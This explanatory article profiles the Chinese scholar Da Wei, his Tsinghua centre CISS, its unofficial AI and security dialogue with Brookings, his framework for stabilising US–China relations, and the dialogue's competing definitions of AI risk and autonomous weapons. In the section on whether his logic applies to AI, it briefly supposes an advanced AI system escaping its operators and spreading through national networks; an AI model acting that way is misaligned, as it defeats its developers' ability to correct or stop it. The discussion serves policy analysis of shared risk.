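# Da Wei on US–China AI Security Dialogue and the Management of Great-Power Risk

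## Who is Da Wei, and what does his centre at Tsinghua do?

Da Wei (达巍) is a Chinese scholar of international relations who studies US foreign and security policy and US–China relations. He directs the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), a think tank at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and is a professor in the university's Department of International Relations. Since October 2019, CISS has held an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security with the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington. It is the longest-documented dialogue of its kind between the two countries and the main reason Da comes up in discussions of AI risk.

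Da is a generalist on US–China relations and has no technical background in AI. Sinification's *How China Should Engage with the US and the World*, a translation of one of his articles, introduced him as one of China's most respected specialists on the United States and a "more moderate voice" at a time when hawks in both countries were growing louder.

### Career

Da earned his first degree, in Chinese literature, and a master's in international relations at the University of International Relations (UIR) in Beijing. His doctorate is from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a government-affiliated research institute where he worked for more than two decades. According to ThinkInChina's *DA Wei*, a profile from his time at CICIR, he headed the president's office and represented the institute in Washington before directing its Institute of American Studies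 from 2013 to 2017. He was also a visiting scholar in Washington, at the Atlantic Council in 2006–2007 and at Johns Hopkins University in 2008–2009.

He left CICIR in September 2017, according to Peking University, and returned to UIR. Delphi Forum's *Da Wei* lists him as assistant president of the university and dean of its department of international politics from 2017 to 2020. His official biography, CISS's *DA Wei*, dates his move to Tsinghua to January 2021. He made further visits, to Stanford in 2024 and to Nanyang Technological University in Singapore in 2025.

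The official biography doesn't say when Da became director of CISS. He was affiliated with the centre before he joined the university. SIIS (2020), the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, listed him as an adjunct senior fellow of CISS at a symposium in December 2020, when the former diplomat Fu Ying chaired the centre. Two undated biographies give him more junior posts, senior research fellow in one and deputy director in the other. On Think Tanks, a think-tank directory, names Fu as the leader of CISS for 2021, nobody for 2022 and Da for 2023. Fu's title was chair, so Da could already have been director under her before the directory named him as leader. The evidence suggests that he became director between 2021 and 2023.

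### CICIR and the policy papers

Da spent longer at CICIR than at any other employer. The most detailed public description of it is *Profile of MSS-Affiliated PRC Foreign Policy Think Tank CICIR* (2011), which the Open Source Center, a US government office, compiled from published material. CICIR then had 380 staff, including 150 research fellows and associate research fellows. It covered the whole world but concentrated on the United States, the subject of 53 percent of the articles on foreign affairs in its main Chinese-language journal between June 2009 and December 2010. CICIR says it submits research to government departments, carries out government-commissioned projects, runs exchanges with foreign scholars and grants postgraduate degrees.

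The "MSS" in the profile's title is the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. Chinese media rarely mention CICIR's connection to the ministry, although a magazine of the official news agency Xinhua called it "subordinate" to the ministry in 2009. CICIR's exact status is disputed. One Hong Kong magazine identified it as the ministry's Eighth Bureau; another agreed that it analyses intelligence for the ministry but denied that it was the Eighth Bureau. Both magazines were anti-Beijing and, in the Open Source Center's judgement, tended to sensationalise. David Shambaugh, a China scholar at George Washington University, held that CICIR answered bureaucratically to the Communist Party's top foreign-policy body, its main customer, while the ministry provided most of its funding.

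Da studied at UIR and later helped to run it. Nearly half of CICIR's senior leaders in 2011 had taught or studied there, and Shambaugh traced the university's establishment to a 1964 order to train intelligence personnel.

Da has therefore spent most of his career in institutions that served the party-state's foreign-policy and security apparatus, but this does not make him an intelligence officer. The biographies cited here record no post in the ministry itself. The Open Source Center found only one senior ministry official who had previously worked at CICIR, Geng Huichang, who was CICIR's president in the early 1990s and became minister in 2007.

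*Vice Chair*, an older biography from Tsinghua's CISS, credits Da with "hundreds of policy papers to Chinese government" and dozens of academic papers. Bush China Foundation's *Da Wei* repeats the policy-paper claim, and Peking University also credits him with more than ten ministerial-level research projects. By count, most of what he has written was for officials. He writes his published articles and gives interviews knowing what the government asks its experts.

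The number is a much weaker measure of influence. The Korea Times (2020) described cut-throat competition among Chinese scholars to get a paper to the party's General Office, whose officials vet what reaches the top leader. CICIR reputedly has its own channel. Leaders who take an interest write comments on a paper or ask for more work on its subject, a practice called *pishi* (批示). Outsiders cannot see these comments, so they cannot tell how many of Da's papers a leader read or whether any of them changed a decision.

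### What such a scholar can say in public

*Whispering advice, roaring praises* (2024), a study by MERICS, a German institute for research on China, sorts Chinese think tanks by how closely they are tied to the state. Official ones sit inside party and government bodies, semi-official ones are attached to organisations such as universities, and "civil" ones have no public parent but must still register with a ministry. CISS fits the semi-official type. Such centres choose much of their own research, but the parent organisation can intervene. At Renmin University, for instance, the party committee can veto a think tank's activities and start disciplinary measures. At Tsinghua, a deputy secretary of the university's party committee heads CISS's management committee, according to the centre's staff list.

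MERICS found that the room for open dissent has shrunk since 2013. Scholars are expected to keep to official positions with foreigners, in closed unofficial meetings as well as in interviews. They need approval to travel or to work with foreign partners, and those who stray too far risk their careers or, in the worst case, their safety. At a seminar in Beijing in October 2023, Chinese scholars complained that the emphasis on official messages made it harder to persuade anyone abroad. Beijing's positions are firmest on subjects such as Taiwan and human rights in Xinjiang.

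Da can be frank within these limits. In November 2023, after the US and Chinese presidents met near San Francisco, he gave an English-language interview to his centre's podcast, which the newsletter Pekingnology published as *Da Wei on China-U.S. Relations following Xi-Biden meeting in San Francisco*. He granted that the US Navy has a legal right to sail through the Taiwan Strait, because most of the water there is high sea. But he laid the political blame on the United States, as Beijing does, calling the voyages a political provocation and saying that the best remedy would be for the United States to reduce or stop them. He also praised a speech by Xi Jinping, China's leader, as "really great".

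MERICS offers three explanations for why a Chinese scholar might depart from the official line. The scholar may be showing courage, the authorities may tolerate the remark because it is useful to them, or they may have arranged it. A remark in English on a foreign platform deserves more suspicion than one in Chinese for a domestic audience, though the second kind can also serve a purpose. This is a reason to rely chiefly on Da's Chinese-language interviews, while keeping in mind that he is limited in what he can say there too.

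The political scientist Mokry (2025), in *Do China's Foreign Policy Experts Matter?*, objects to treating such people as mere mouthpieces. She calls them "politically embedded", meaning that the same scholar may shape policy, repeat the official account and explain China to foreigners. She found that scholars had more influence when they were closer to the state and when the leadership wanted more advice. Demand for advice from university scholars fell after 2016, when Xi tightened ideological control over campuses, while think tanks gained money and status from 2015 onward. Da belongs to both groups, as a professor who runs a think tank. His commissioned work suggests that he is close to the state, but by Mokry's account closeness alone does not show whether anyone in power is listening at a given moment.

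### CISS and the people who do its AI work

Tsinghua set up CISS on 7 November 2018 to offer policy suggestions to decision-makers, according to CISS's *External Security Risks for China 2026* (2026). The centre says its mission is to serve China's foreign policy and national security. Its founding chair, Fu Ying, joined the foreign ministry in 1978 and became a vice minister and ambassador to the Philippines, Australia and the United Kingdom. She was also a senior figure in the national legislature's foreign affairs committee. Her career gave the new centre access to officials and foreign counterparts that a university department would have taken years to build.

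The centre is small, with a director, three deputy directors and a handful of research fellows, postdoctoral researchers and doctoral students. Its academic committee includes senior outsiders such as Wang Jisi of Peking University, one of China's best-known scholars of the United States, and Yao Yunzhu of the China Association of Military Science. CISS runs two standing programmes besides its research. China Forum, of which Da is vice chair, handles international exchange, and CISS Youth trains younger people for policy work.

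Most of the centre's writing on AI comes from Da's colleagues. Xiao Qian, a deputy director, is also vice dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance and heads the university's office of international affairs. Sun Chenghao and Dong Ting, both associate research fellows, also write on AI and security. Fu addresses the subject at length in *Intelligence, Humanity, and Major-Power Responsibility*, which discusses the military dangers of AI through a book by Henry Kissinger, Eric Schmidt and Daniel Huttenlocher, and defends China's record on AI governance. Da's own recent scholarship is on other subjects. His May 2026 paper with the doctoral student Zhou Wuhua is about strategic stability between the United States and China in general, and appeared in *Contemporary International Relations*, the journal of his old institute.

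The centre's AI work has recently moved towards biology. CISS held a forum on AI and biosecurity on 30 October 2026. On 19 November it hosted a delegation from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American organisation that works on nuclear and biological dangers, to discuss AI and biotechnology.

### Track I and Track II

Diplomats call official talks between governments Track I. Track II talks are unofficial discussions between experts, often including former officials. Participants may report to their governments afterwards but cannot make commitments on their behalf. Track 1.5 talks include both serving officials and outside experts.

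Governments that distrust each other have practical reasons to tolerate Track II dialogue. It keeps a conversation going when official contacts have broken down. It also lets a government test an idea through a scholar without officially proposing it. MERICS describes one private Chinese think tank as useful to Beijing in this way. The foreign side learns what people close to the Chinese government worry about. However, a Chinese participant may be delivering a message, and the results are hard for outsiders to check because such meetings seldom publish a record.

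AI gave both sides a particular reason to use it. Fu complained that the US government had shown little willingness to engage with China on international AI governance, but the scholars' talks with Brookings continued.

Da also takes part in broader Track II work. From 8 to 12 February 2026 he was in New York for the third meeting of a senior-level dialogue between the Chinese People's Institute of Foreign Affairs and the National Committee on U.S.–China Relations. The centre's notice of the trip, CISS's *达巍随团赴美国出席中美高级别二轨对话第三次会议* (2026), lists among the Chinese delegates a former executive deputy director of the party's central foreign affairs office, a former deputy governor of the central bank and a former deputy head of the military's office for international cooperation. Da was the only delegate listed with a university post who attended in person; Wu Xinbo of Fudan University joined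 online. The delegates did not represent the government, but several had spent their careers in it, and officials in Beijing would know whom to ask about the meeting.

### The World Peace Forum and the podcast

Tsinghua also hosts a much more public event, the annual World Peace Forum on international security. It organises the forum with the Chinese People's Institute of Foreign Affairs, which led the New York delegation. The thirteenth forum met in Beijing from 2 to 4 July 2025 and had two panels on AI, one on risks and regulation and the other on its use in armed conflict.

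According to Xinhua (2025), many participants agreed that decisions over life and death should stay with people. Balthasar Staehelin of the International Committee of the Red Cross appealed to international humanitarian law, the rules that govern conduct in war. Bruno Angelet, the Belgian ambassador, argued that a person must answer for a decision even when a person has delegated it to a system.

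Xiao Qian explained why that is difficult. If a drone misidentifies a target, she said, blame could fall on the programmer, the commander or the machine, and many AI systems are so opaque that it is nearly impossible to check whether their use complies with the law. She added that even the smallest consensus on AI governance was extremely difficult to reach, and that governments had paid little attention to scientists' warnings about military AI. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, said geopolitical tension was the greatest risk to international cooperation. Christian Bessiere, from France, wanted a strong independent body to guide regulation but warned that too much oversight could stifle innovation.

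Xiao was the only speaker from CISS in Xinhua's account. Da was away for at least the last two days because he was teaching at a summer school in Russia from 3 to 7 July (CISS, *DA Wei Visits Russia for Teaching and Academic Exchange*, 2025).

Xiao also leads the centre's newest AI programme, an English-language podcast called *SinoAI Insights*. CISS released the first episode, *Between Rivalry and Risks* (2026), on 15 May 2026, around the time of President Donald Trump's visit to China. Xiao was host and executive producer. Her guests were Sun Chenghao, Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University and Gu Dengchen, a non-resident fellow of CISS who works on industrial policy. They discussed AI and nuclear command, American controls on chip exports, misuse by non-state groups, and "distillation", the training of one AI model on the outputs of another. The episode ended with the question of whether Chinese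 scholars were still optimistic about AI governance. The credits do not list Da, and any role he has in the podcast is undocumented. His role in the centre's general programme is clearer. In March 2026, for example, he moderated a CISS lecture by the Shanghai scholar Yang Jiemian on international disorder and global governance.

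## How does Da Wei think US–China rivalry can be kept under control?

Da assumes that the United States and China will compete for a long time and that neither will get everything it wants. He focuses on how to stop the competition from turning into a war or a complete economic break. He gave his fullest recent account in an interview with the Chinese magazine *Phoenix Weekly*, published on 24 September 2026, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington.

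### Adjustment

Da calls the task "adjustment" (*tiaoshi*, 调适). The two governments go through the relationship field by field, cutting the ties that ought to go and keeping the rest. They keep reviewing these decisions, because a severed tie may turn out to be worth restoring and a surviving one may have to be cut later. Da expects ordinary trade to continue alongside decoupling (the deliberate cutting of trade, investment or technology ties) in critical fields. He doesn't expect adjustment to transform the relationship.

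Da Wei offers no rule for deciding which ties the two countries should cut. In a November 2026 interview, Yicai Global's *China-US Ties Prove More Resilient Than Expected, Tsinghua Scholar Says*, he said that unconditional interdependence had its problems and that governments now have to draw a line between security and development. He did not know whether the right mix for supply chains would be 70 percent development and 30 percent security, or something else. He thinks the two sides can find a tolerable tariff level only by raising and lowering tariffs. Such adjustment therefore suits governments that already want to bargain, but it gives little guidance when Washington sees a tie as a security threat and Beijing sees cutting it as an attack.

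In a 2018 essay in *China International Strategy Review*, Da described China and the United States as countries of comparable weight but different kinds within one international system. He wrote that each had begun to reject the other, using the medical term for transplant rejection, and that this had produced a trend towards decoupling. When relations warmed in late 2021, he warned in an essay on the CISS website that this was a tactical change within a competition that had begun at the end of 2017. After the San Francisco summit of November 2023, he wrote of a "new normal". In *Dynamics and Lessons of the “New Normal” in Sino-U.S. Relations*, he says both sides now accept that tension will last, that full-scale conflict is unacceptable and that neither will fully reach its goals. He adds that both have seen that their economies and societies can withstand intense competition.

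### Four shocks and four recoveries

Da counts four rounds of crisis and stabilisation since 2018.

| Round | Shock | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Trade war, from 2018 | "Phase one" trade agreement, 2020 |
| 2 | Covid-19 pandemic, from February 2020 | Bali summit, November 2022 |
| 3 | Chinese balloon over the United States, early 2023 | San Francisco summit, November 2023 |
| 4 | "Liberation Day" tariffs, April 2025 | Busan summit, October 2025 |

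Da Wei infers that the relationship is resilient. Presidents from both American parties, with different policies, eventually calmed each crisis, so he thinks the cause must lie in the structure of the relationship, in which neither country can tolerate a complete breakdown. The later recoveries were faster, which gives his view some support. The second took almost three years, while the third and fourth took less than one year each.

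Four cases are still thin evidence, and the count depends on hindsight. It omits the thaw that Da wrote about in November 2021, presumably because that thaw did not last. An essay from CIRSD, a think tank, dates the current calm to an agreement in London in June 2025 rather than to Busan. The record suggests that Washington and Beijing can recover from a trade war, but it does not show how they would behave after a deadly military clash, such as a collision that killed sailors or pilots, because none of the four shocks involved one.

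### Three rebalancings

Da divides the practical work into three "rebalancings": economic dependence, the geopolitical situation in Asia, and communication, with the leaders managing the relationship from the top. He gave much of the detail in *America and China Can Have a Normal Relationship* (2025), a *Foreign Affairs* essay published in the week of the Busan summit. He uses "normal" to mean cool but not hostile.

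Da wrote that for decades China relied on American finance and technology while the United States relied on cheap Chinese manufactures. He wants the two countries to depend on each other more evenly, for example through large-scale Chinese investment in electric vehicles and batteries in the United States, confined to sectors that both governments approve. In *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a DigiChina forum of specialists, Cory Combs of the consultancy Trivium China argued that the new US–China Board of Investment could provide a route for such investment and let Chinese battery technology into the United States, which he said could not catch up by itself in the foreseeable future. Four months later Da said the board had done little. He was also unimpressed by a plan to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods, and said that $300 billion would make a real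 difference.

In his essay, Da proposes that the United States fly fewer reconnaissance missions and sail fewer "freedom of navigation" operations near China's coast, using satellites instead. He also wants President Trump to formally oppose Taiwanese independence. In return, Beijing could hold fewer military exercises and expand exchanges with the island. Da reasons that Chinese leaders have less reason to rush to use force if they still hope for peaceful unification.

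Satellites can replace some reconnaissance flights, but they cannot replace freedom of navigation operations. The US Navy runs those operations to challenge maritime claims it considers excessive, as Da explained in the 2023 interview that Pekingnology published, and a satellite cannot challenge a claim. The Taiwan exchange is also lopsided, because Washington would change a declared position while Beijing could resume its exercises at any time. Da told *Phoenix Weekly* that Beijing would refuse to trade directly over Taiwan, because it believes Washington already owes it restraint there, but that it might respond to American concerns on other subjects.

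Da Wei sees modest progress so far. Communication between the leaders has improved most, while there has been a little movement on the economic side and only tentative steps on the geopolitical side. He thinks a stable geopolitical balance might take seven or eight years, and that nothing can happen on either the economic or the geopolitical side without contact between the leaders.

The most advanced part of the programme therefore also depends most on the two presidents personally. In August 2025 Da told the South China Morning Post that "we cannot just rely on the two presidents", in an interview that Sinification republished as *Negotiating Stability*. A year later he still described most channels as ad hoc, unlike the regular dialogues of earlier decades. He partly blames Trump's second-term officials for waiting for the president's instructions and starting little themselves. In a November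 2026 *Foreign Affairs* essay, *China Is Preparing for the End of Detente*, Yun Sun expects a hawkish backlash in Washington after Trump leaves office.

### Why military contact comes first

When asked which channel was most urgently missing, Da named contact between the two armed forces, which he called the cornerstone of strategic stability. In 2023 he had explained that leaders need a hotline in a crisis, and that officers who meet regularly learn how the other side sees a place such as the South China Sea, even if they disagree. He also said the two militaries could in time agree on what to do when aircraft or ships collide, so that a small accident does not grow into a war.

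Many Chinese dislike the idea of "guardrails". Da said he had heard military officers, among others, object that Americans ask for them so they can go on infringing China's interests without getting hurt. He called the argument reasonable, and he did not expect the United States to end what he regards as provocations. He still supported the talks because he did not want soldiers to die, or a war to start, over a minor incident.

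An American account of a closed-door crisis simulation supports Da Wei's view of the danger. In *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability*, Swaine (2026) reports that the American team believed it was signalling restraint while the Chinese team saw preparations for combat, so the situation could get worse without hostile intentions on either side.

### Constructive strategic stability

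In May 2026 Xi and Trump agreed in Beijing to work towards a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". Teng (2026), in *A new vision of China-U.S. relations*, quotes the Chinese foreign ministry's summary of what this means: cooperation as the mainstay, competition within proper limits, manageable differences and a peace that both sides can expect to last. That is much broader than the meaning nuclear strategists give "strategic stability", which is a situation in which neither side gains by striking first. At their September summit the presidents added that the relationship should rest on "respect, fairness and reciprocity", Xinhua reported.

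Da used the term "strategic stability" long before it became official wording, in the title of his 2015 essay *Sino-U.S. Relations: New Cold War or Strategic Stability?*, though this doesn't show that he had any part in the official wording. He now defines it as an equilibrium in which the two countries avoid further deterioration in relations and cooperate where their interests meet. He expects mechanisms to put this concept into practice while Trump is in office, but no new overarching concept.

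The two governments may not mean the same thing by "strategic stability". Liu, in *China and the U.S. Agreed to 'Strategic Stability' in Beijing*, warns that the phrase could restrain the rivalry, conceal it, or become a bargain made without consulting other countries. ChinaFile's *We Can Live with China (But Drop 'Constructive Strategic Stability')* (2026) urges Washington to abandon the phrase, complaining that Xi had won control of the summit's agenda before Trump landed.

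### Mutually assured disruption

Da and his colleagues used to call trade the ballast of the relationship, the weight that keeps a ship steady. By late 2023 he thought the ballast had come loose and was rolling around the ship, but he also thought that without it the two countries would drift into a cold war. More recently, he has used the idea of "mutually assured disruption" (确保相互干扰), adapted from nuclear deterrence, to explain how economic ties can still restrain two governments that distrust those ties. Each side can damage the other's economy badly enough that both have reason to stop escalating.

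Others have used the phrase or its logic too. Carnegie Endowment's *Rocks vs. Chips* (February 2025) refers to the "grim prospect" of mutually assured disruption. Toda Peace Institute's *China–US Relations After Trump's Beijing Visit* uses a similar term, abbreviated to MAED. The Chinese scholar Xu Qiyuan made the comparison with nuclear deterrence in The Korea Times, and added in *Managing Sino-American interdependence* (Xu, 2026) that interdependence cannot guarantee peace, but peace is more fragile without it.

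Da's example is rare earths, seventeen metals whose uses include the strong magnets in electric vehicles, drones and F-35 fighters. The Carnegie Endowment reported that China supplied more than 90 percent of American demand for them. The United States can deny China advanced chips and the machines that make them. But if Washington tightens its chip controls, Beijing can withhold magnets, which would leave American factories short and make further pressure more harmful to the United States. Da thinks this prospect limits how far the United States will go. He believes the two countries can do real damage to each other but can't cripple each other.

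The events of 2025 only partly fit the idea. Mutual disruption seems to have ended that year's two trade confrontations sooner, but it didn't prevent them. They broke out within six months, in spring and in October, although the two countries already depended on each other. Both sides held back after each had shown what it could do. By May 2026, as Junmin Wang of the University of Memphis noted in the DigiChina forum, China had suspended its rare-earth controls until November 2026 and the United States had relaxed some controls on AI chips.

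Da doesn't think the balance is permanent either. If the United States solves its rare-earth problem, he expects the contest to intensify again, with the outcome depending on whether China has found another source of leverage. Each round would push the two sides to a new equilibrium, which he defines as one that both find unsatisfactory but can accept. Rare-earth leverage differs greatly from nuclear deterrence. Every Chinese export ban gives Americans, Europeans, Japanese and others a reason to pay for mines elsewhere, whereas threatening to use a missile submarine doesn't make it less dangerous. The Carnegie Endowment judged that China, by showing it was willing to use minerals as a weapon, had started a process that could make that weapon obsolete.

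How long the present balance lasts therefore depends partly on mining and refining. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute denies that the United States can end its dependence quickly or painlessly. If he is right, the restraint would last for some years. NCAFP (2026), the National Committee on American Foreign Policy, points to another weakness, which is that both governments are adding legal and regulatory weapons and may misjudge which of them has the upper hand. This kind of leverage is harder to measure than a nuclear arsenal, because nobody knows in advance how many weeks a car industry can go without magnets.

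### Export controls and China's new confidence

Da accepts some American export controls. In the August 2025 interview he said that a country may reasonably keep its technology out of a rival's armed forces, and may want more than one supplier of basic medicines. He objects to controls whose only purpose is to slow China's economic or technological growth. He said many Chinese see the controls as the "hardest evidence" that Washington does not want China to lead in advanced industries. Lifting at least some of them and ending the "hollowing out" of the American one-China policy would, he said, improve Chinese opinion of the United States.

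Da's distinction is clear in principle but hard to apply to AI chips. The same chips can train a commercial chatbot or a system for choosing targets, so an American official can defend a rule on military grounds while a Chinese company experiences it as economic containment. Da doesn't say how to decide such cases. François Godement, a French China scholar who introduced the interview for Sinification, found few concessions in it. Beijing would get looser technology controls and regular dialogues, and would give up little except its hope of very low tariffs.

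Da also thinks the controls have failed to stop China. He attributes the country's new confidence to three events: the success of DeepSeek and other Chinese technology companies, which showed that China could innovate under restrictions; Beijing's decision to answer American tariffs in kind; and its demonstration of power over rare earths. Before Trump's second term, he said, Chinese people tended to see American measures as a threat to the country's survival. Now many believe that the United States might be unable to contain China even if it wants to. He says anxiety has fallen, although trust has not grown.

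DeepSeek is good evidence that the controls did not halt Chinese AI, but weaker evidence that they did no harm. The Carnegie Endowment concluded that they had delayed Chinese progress without stopping it, and noted that Chinese buyers had stockpiled restricted goods and used shell companies. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute wrote in May 2026 that leading Chinese AI companies still wanted Nvidia's H200 chip for work that domestic chips could not do, while security officials in Beijing worried about relying on it.

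Da told Yicai Global that Americans had learned how expensive decoupling is, and that in high technology it can defeat its own purpose. He believes most of the decoupling that was going to happen already has. Ties that survived the past eight years will probably last, and trade and investment could grow.

Da Wei says much less about how chip controls affect cooperation on AI. In the interviews cited here, he links the controls to general Chinese resentment of the United States and attributes the difficulty of AI talks to other causes, such as the lack of shared definitions. These interviews are not evidence that he shares the common view that chip controls directly obstruct talks on AI safety.

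### The 2026 *Foreign Affairs* essay and its critics

Da presented these ideas to American readers in *The Emerging U.S.-China Détente*, published on 8 September 2026, about two weeks before Xi's visit. Responding to observers in Washington who had dismissed constructive strategic stability as empty words, he wrote that the two countries had agreed on how to define their relationship for the first time in more than a decade. The subtitle describes a "confident Beijing" and a "pragmatic Washington". Da argued that Beijing, which once rejected the American description of the relationship as strategic competition, is now more confident that it can manage such competition. He called the coming summit a "rare opportunity" to limit how far relations could deteriorate.

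In Semafor's *Prominent Chinese scholar signals optimism over Trump-Xi summit* (2026), a former head of China analysis at the CIA suggested that Beijing had probably approved the essay. If so, the essay shows what the leadership wanted Americans to hear before the summit. But this is an inference, and official approval would not mean that Da was insincere. Much of his argument follows from what he had been writing since 2021, and the main addition is his new confidence. Semafor also quoted a former chief economist of Morgan Stanley, who doubted that the summit would bring major breakthroughs because earlier ones had "generally produced little of great substance".

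Several critics accept that relations are calmer and ask who benefits. Chatham House's *Trump–Xi summit will be about managing US–China rivalry, not resolving it* (2026) observed that stability gives both sides time and that everything depends on how each uses it. Tracking People's Daily's *The Deal Beijing Offered Trump*, a reading of Chinese commentaries, found that Beijing wanted breathing room; one commentator wrote that stability "wins time and space for our development". Levin (2026) feared in *America Has Lost Its Leverage Over China* that Trump and Xi could lock in a Chinese advantage for years. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *A New and Dangerous Era for US-China Ties* listed possible harms to American technology, allies and Taiwan's security, and judged US policy closer to accommodation than Nixon's détente had been.

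These critics can find some support in Da's own writing. In 2025 he predicted that a confident China would keep developing and might improve its standing relative to the United States. So far as he answers them, he says that Washington also gains, because unrestrained competition was hurting it. That is a fair reply to anyone who wants to resume the trade war, but it doesn't settle whether the United States is using the pause as well as China is. Ryan Hass of Brookings, writing a day after Da's essay, doubted that the mood in Beijing had softened much. In *Why Beijing isn’t taking the bait with Trump*, Hass (2026) found that Beijing had "not let its guard down" despite Trump's conciliatory gestures.

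### Does the same logic work for AI?

Mutual disruption depends on each government having something it can withhold. Beijing can stop shipping magnets and resume when Washington lifts a restriction. Mutual disruption affects AI through the supply chain, because chips are one of the main things the two sides bargain over.

The risk of losing control of an advanced AI system, so that its developers can no longer correct or stop it, however, gives the United States and China each a reason to be careful but no leverage over the other. If an American system escaped its operators and spread through both countries' networks, Washington could not have offered beforehand to call the accident off, and Beijing could not have prevented it by threatening to cause an accident of its own. The shared risk may even leave both countries less careful than they should be, because the one that slows down to make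 its systems safer falls behind while its rival shares the benefit.

AI can also threaten one country more than the other. Lee reported that Anthropic's limited release of Mythos, a model that is very good at finding security flaws, changed minds in China in the spring of 2026. Officials there began to worry that American companies would build powerful cyber tools and deny China access, leaving Chinese telecom and logistics systems exposed. For now, the United States holds most of this leverage, so the situation is closer to the one before China discovered the power of its rare earths than to mutual deterrence.

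Da has not claimed that mutual disruption covers AI safety. He told Yicai Global that the AI rivalry is "almost a zero-sum game" with little room for negotiation, but that both countries have an interest in preventing uncontrollable AI and misuse by terrorists and others. He expects negotiations to focus increasingly on those shared dangers. Others want the same channels for different reasons. Triolo argues for crisis communication and for letting China share in the defensive uses of frontier models. Wang, in *From Strategic Rivalry to Strategic Stability*, thinks that continuing to talk about AI misuse and autonomous weapons would give the presidents' formula real institutional meaning.

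Da's case for military contact is the part of his framework that applies best to AI. Like an AI accident, a collision at sea is something neither side wants and neither can use as a threat. His remedy is hotlines, regular meetings and agreed procedures, and the two governments could do much of this for AI without trusting each other. Checking compliance would be harder than at sea, where a captain can see the other ship, because neither government can see inside the other's AI laboratories. Da says that nobody yet has a mature plan for checking even a promise to keep nuclear launch systems under human control.

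## What have the unofficial AI dialogues run by his centre produced?

The Brookings–CISS dialogue has produced two parallel glossaries of AI terms, a few agreed principles on military AI and a growing number of proposals signed by individual participants. Some participants also say it contributed to the two presidents' 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, but the evidence for that is weaker.

### How the Brookings–CISS dialogue works

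The dialogue grew out of the World Peace Forum of July 2019, where CISS held a session on AI governance. In a public Brookings webinar, *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025), Xiao Qian recalled that Brookings then approached Fu Ying about talks on AI and national security. Brookings and CISS both date the first round to October 2019, although Da dates the dialogue from 2018 and Chris Meserole, who helped set it up at Brookings, also remembered "2018 or so".

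The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation funded the meetings, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. The teams met in third countries, at least twice in Munich, and online during the pandemic. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) count 14 rounds by June 2026, or about two a year, in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*.

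The teams published nothing for the first few years, which Meserole thinks helped them trust each other. Before the early rounds, each side wrote memos for the other, and he found the memos about AI failures most useful. A government is tempted to skip its own safety work to keep up if it believes its rival doesn't know about these failures and will deploy the systems anyway. The memos gave participants an answer to people at home who made this argument.

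The teams also played through crises. Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs wargaming at the Hoover Institution, wrote scenarios about disinformation, accidents with AI-enabled weapons and the use of AI in nuclear decisions. She didn't specify which country had caused the accident, and when the teams met in person she could put Americans and Chinese on the same side. At other times the Chinese wrote the scenarios. Schneider said each side's choice of scenarios showed what it feared most.

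Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defense for policy, was leading the American delegation by January 2025. On the Chinese side, Xiao appears to run the work from day to day. She attended the first round, is listed first in the glossary working group, and spoke for the dialogue alongside the American participant R. David Edelman at a UN conference in Geneva in 2026.

Da's documented role is much smaller. The imprint of CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) lists Xiao as editor and Da as the person who approved its release. Da was not on the webinar panel or in the 14-member glossary group of 2024, and he did not write any of the 2026 essays. As director he is responsible for what the centre publishes, but there is no documentation of whether he has attended any of the rounds.

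### Why there are two glossaries

Early in the talks, the teams found that they lacked shared definitions of basic terms. Each team wrote its own list instead of negotiating a single one, so that readers could compare the two. The teams drew on their governments' documents where they could. Brookings (2024) stresses that none of the American definitions is official.

Xiao said that a glossary of nuclear terms by the five recognised nuclear powers had encouraged the teams, but that it had taken ten years of difficult discussion. Two separate lists were quicker to produce, and they showed disagreements that a joint text might have hidden with vague wording. Dong Ting, who joined the terminology group in 2023, said that discussing terms created meeting points when more substantive dialogue had become difficult.

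The first lists came out in August 2024. At the twelfth round, in Munich on 13–14 February 2025, the two sides proposed 20 terms related to AI risk and each defined nine of them, according to CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). Both centres published the results that March. The American additions included catastrophic risk, unintentional escalation and strategic stability. A tenth term, "loss of control", followed on 20 January 2026.

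### One term, two meanings

The term "autonomous weapon" best shows why the exercise was needed. The American definition comes from a Pentagon directive. The Chinese definition in CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) comes from a paper that China submitted to UN talks in 2022.

| | American glossary | Chinese glossary |
|---|---|---|
| Basic test | Once activated, the weapon can select and engage targets without further action by an operator | Autonomous weapons fall into two classes, "unacceptable" and "acceptable" |
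| If an operator can still stop it | It is still an autonomous weapon | It is "acceptable", provided that people can intervene at any time and its use complies with the laws of war |
| Legal consequence | None follows from the definition | States should ban the first class and regulate the second |

An "unacceptable" weapon in the Chinese sense has five features: it is lethal, operates without human intervention throughout its mission, cannot be stopped once it has started, kills regardless of the circumstances or the target, and learns in ways that go beyond what people can predict.

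Suppose the two governments were negotiating over a drone that circles a battlefield, picks out a radar station by itself and dives on it, while a controller can still call off the attack. This drone is an autonomous weapon under the American definition but probably acceptable under the Chinese one. If the negotiators agreed to "ban autonomous weapons", the Americans could think the ban covered such drones while the Chinese thought it didn't.

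Beijing could also support a ban on "unacceptable" weapons without giving up much, since few armies want a weapon they cannot stop. In the Chinese text, the criteria are "not limited to" these five, so a negotiator would have to ask whether a weapon that meets only four of them counts.

The Chinese wording is sometimes stricter than the American. For "meaningful human control", the Chinese experts want a person to confirm the decision at critical points, including just before a strike. The American definition requires informed decisions by operators, enough information to judge whether an attack is lawful, and proper testing and training. If a well-informed officer fires a missile into an area and the missile then selects which ship to hit, that might meet the American definition but not the Chinese one.

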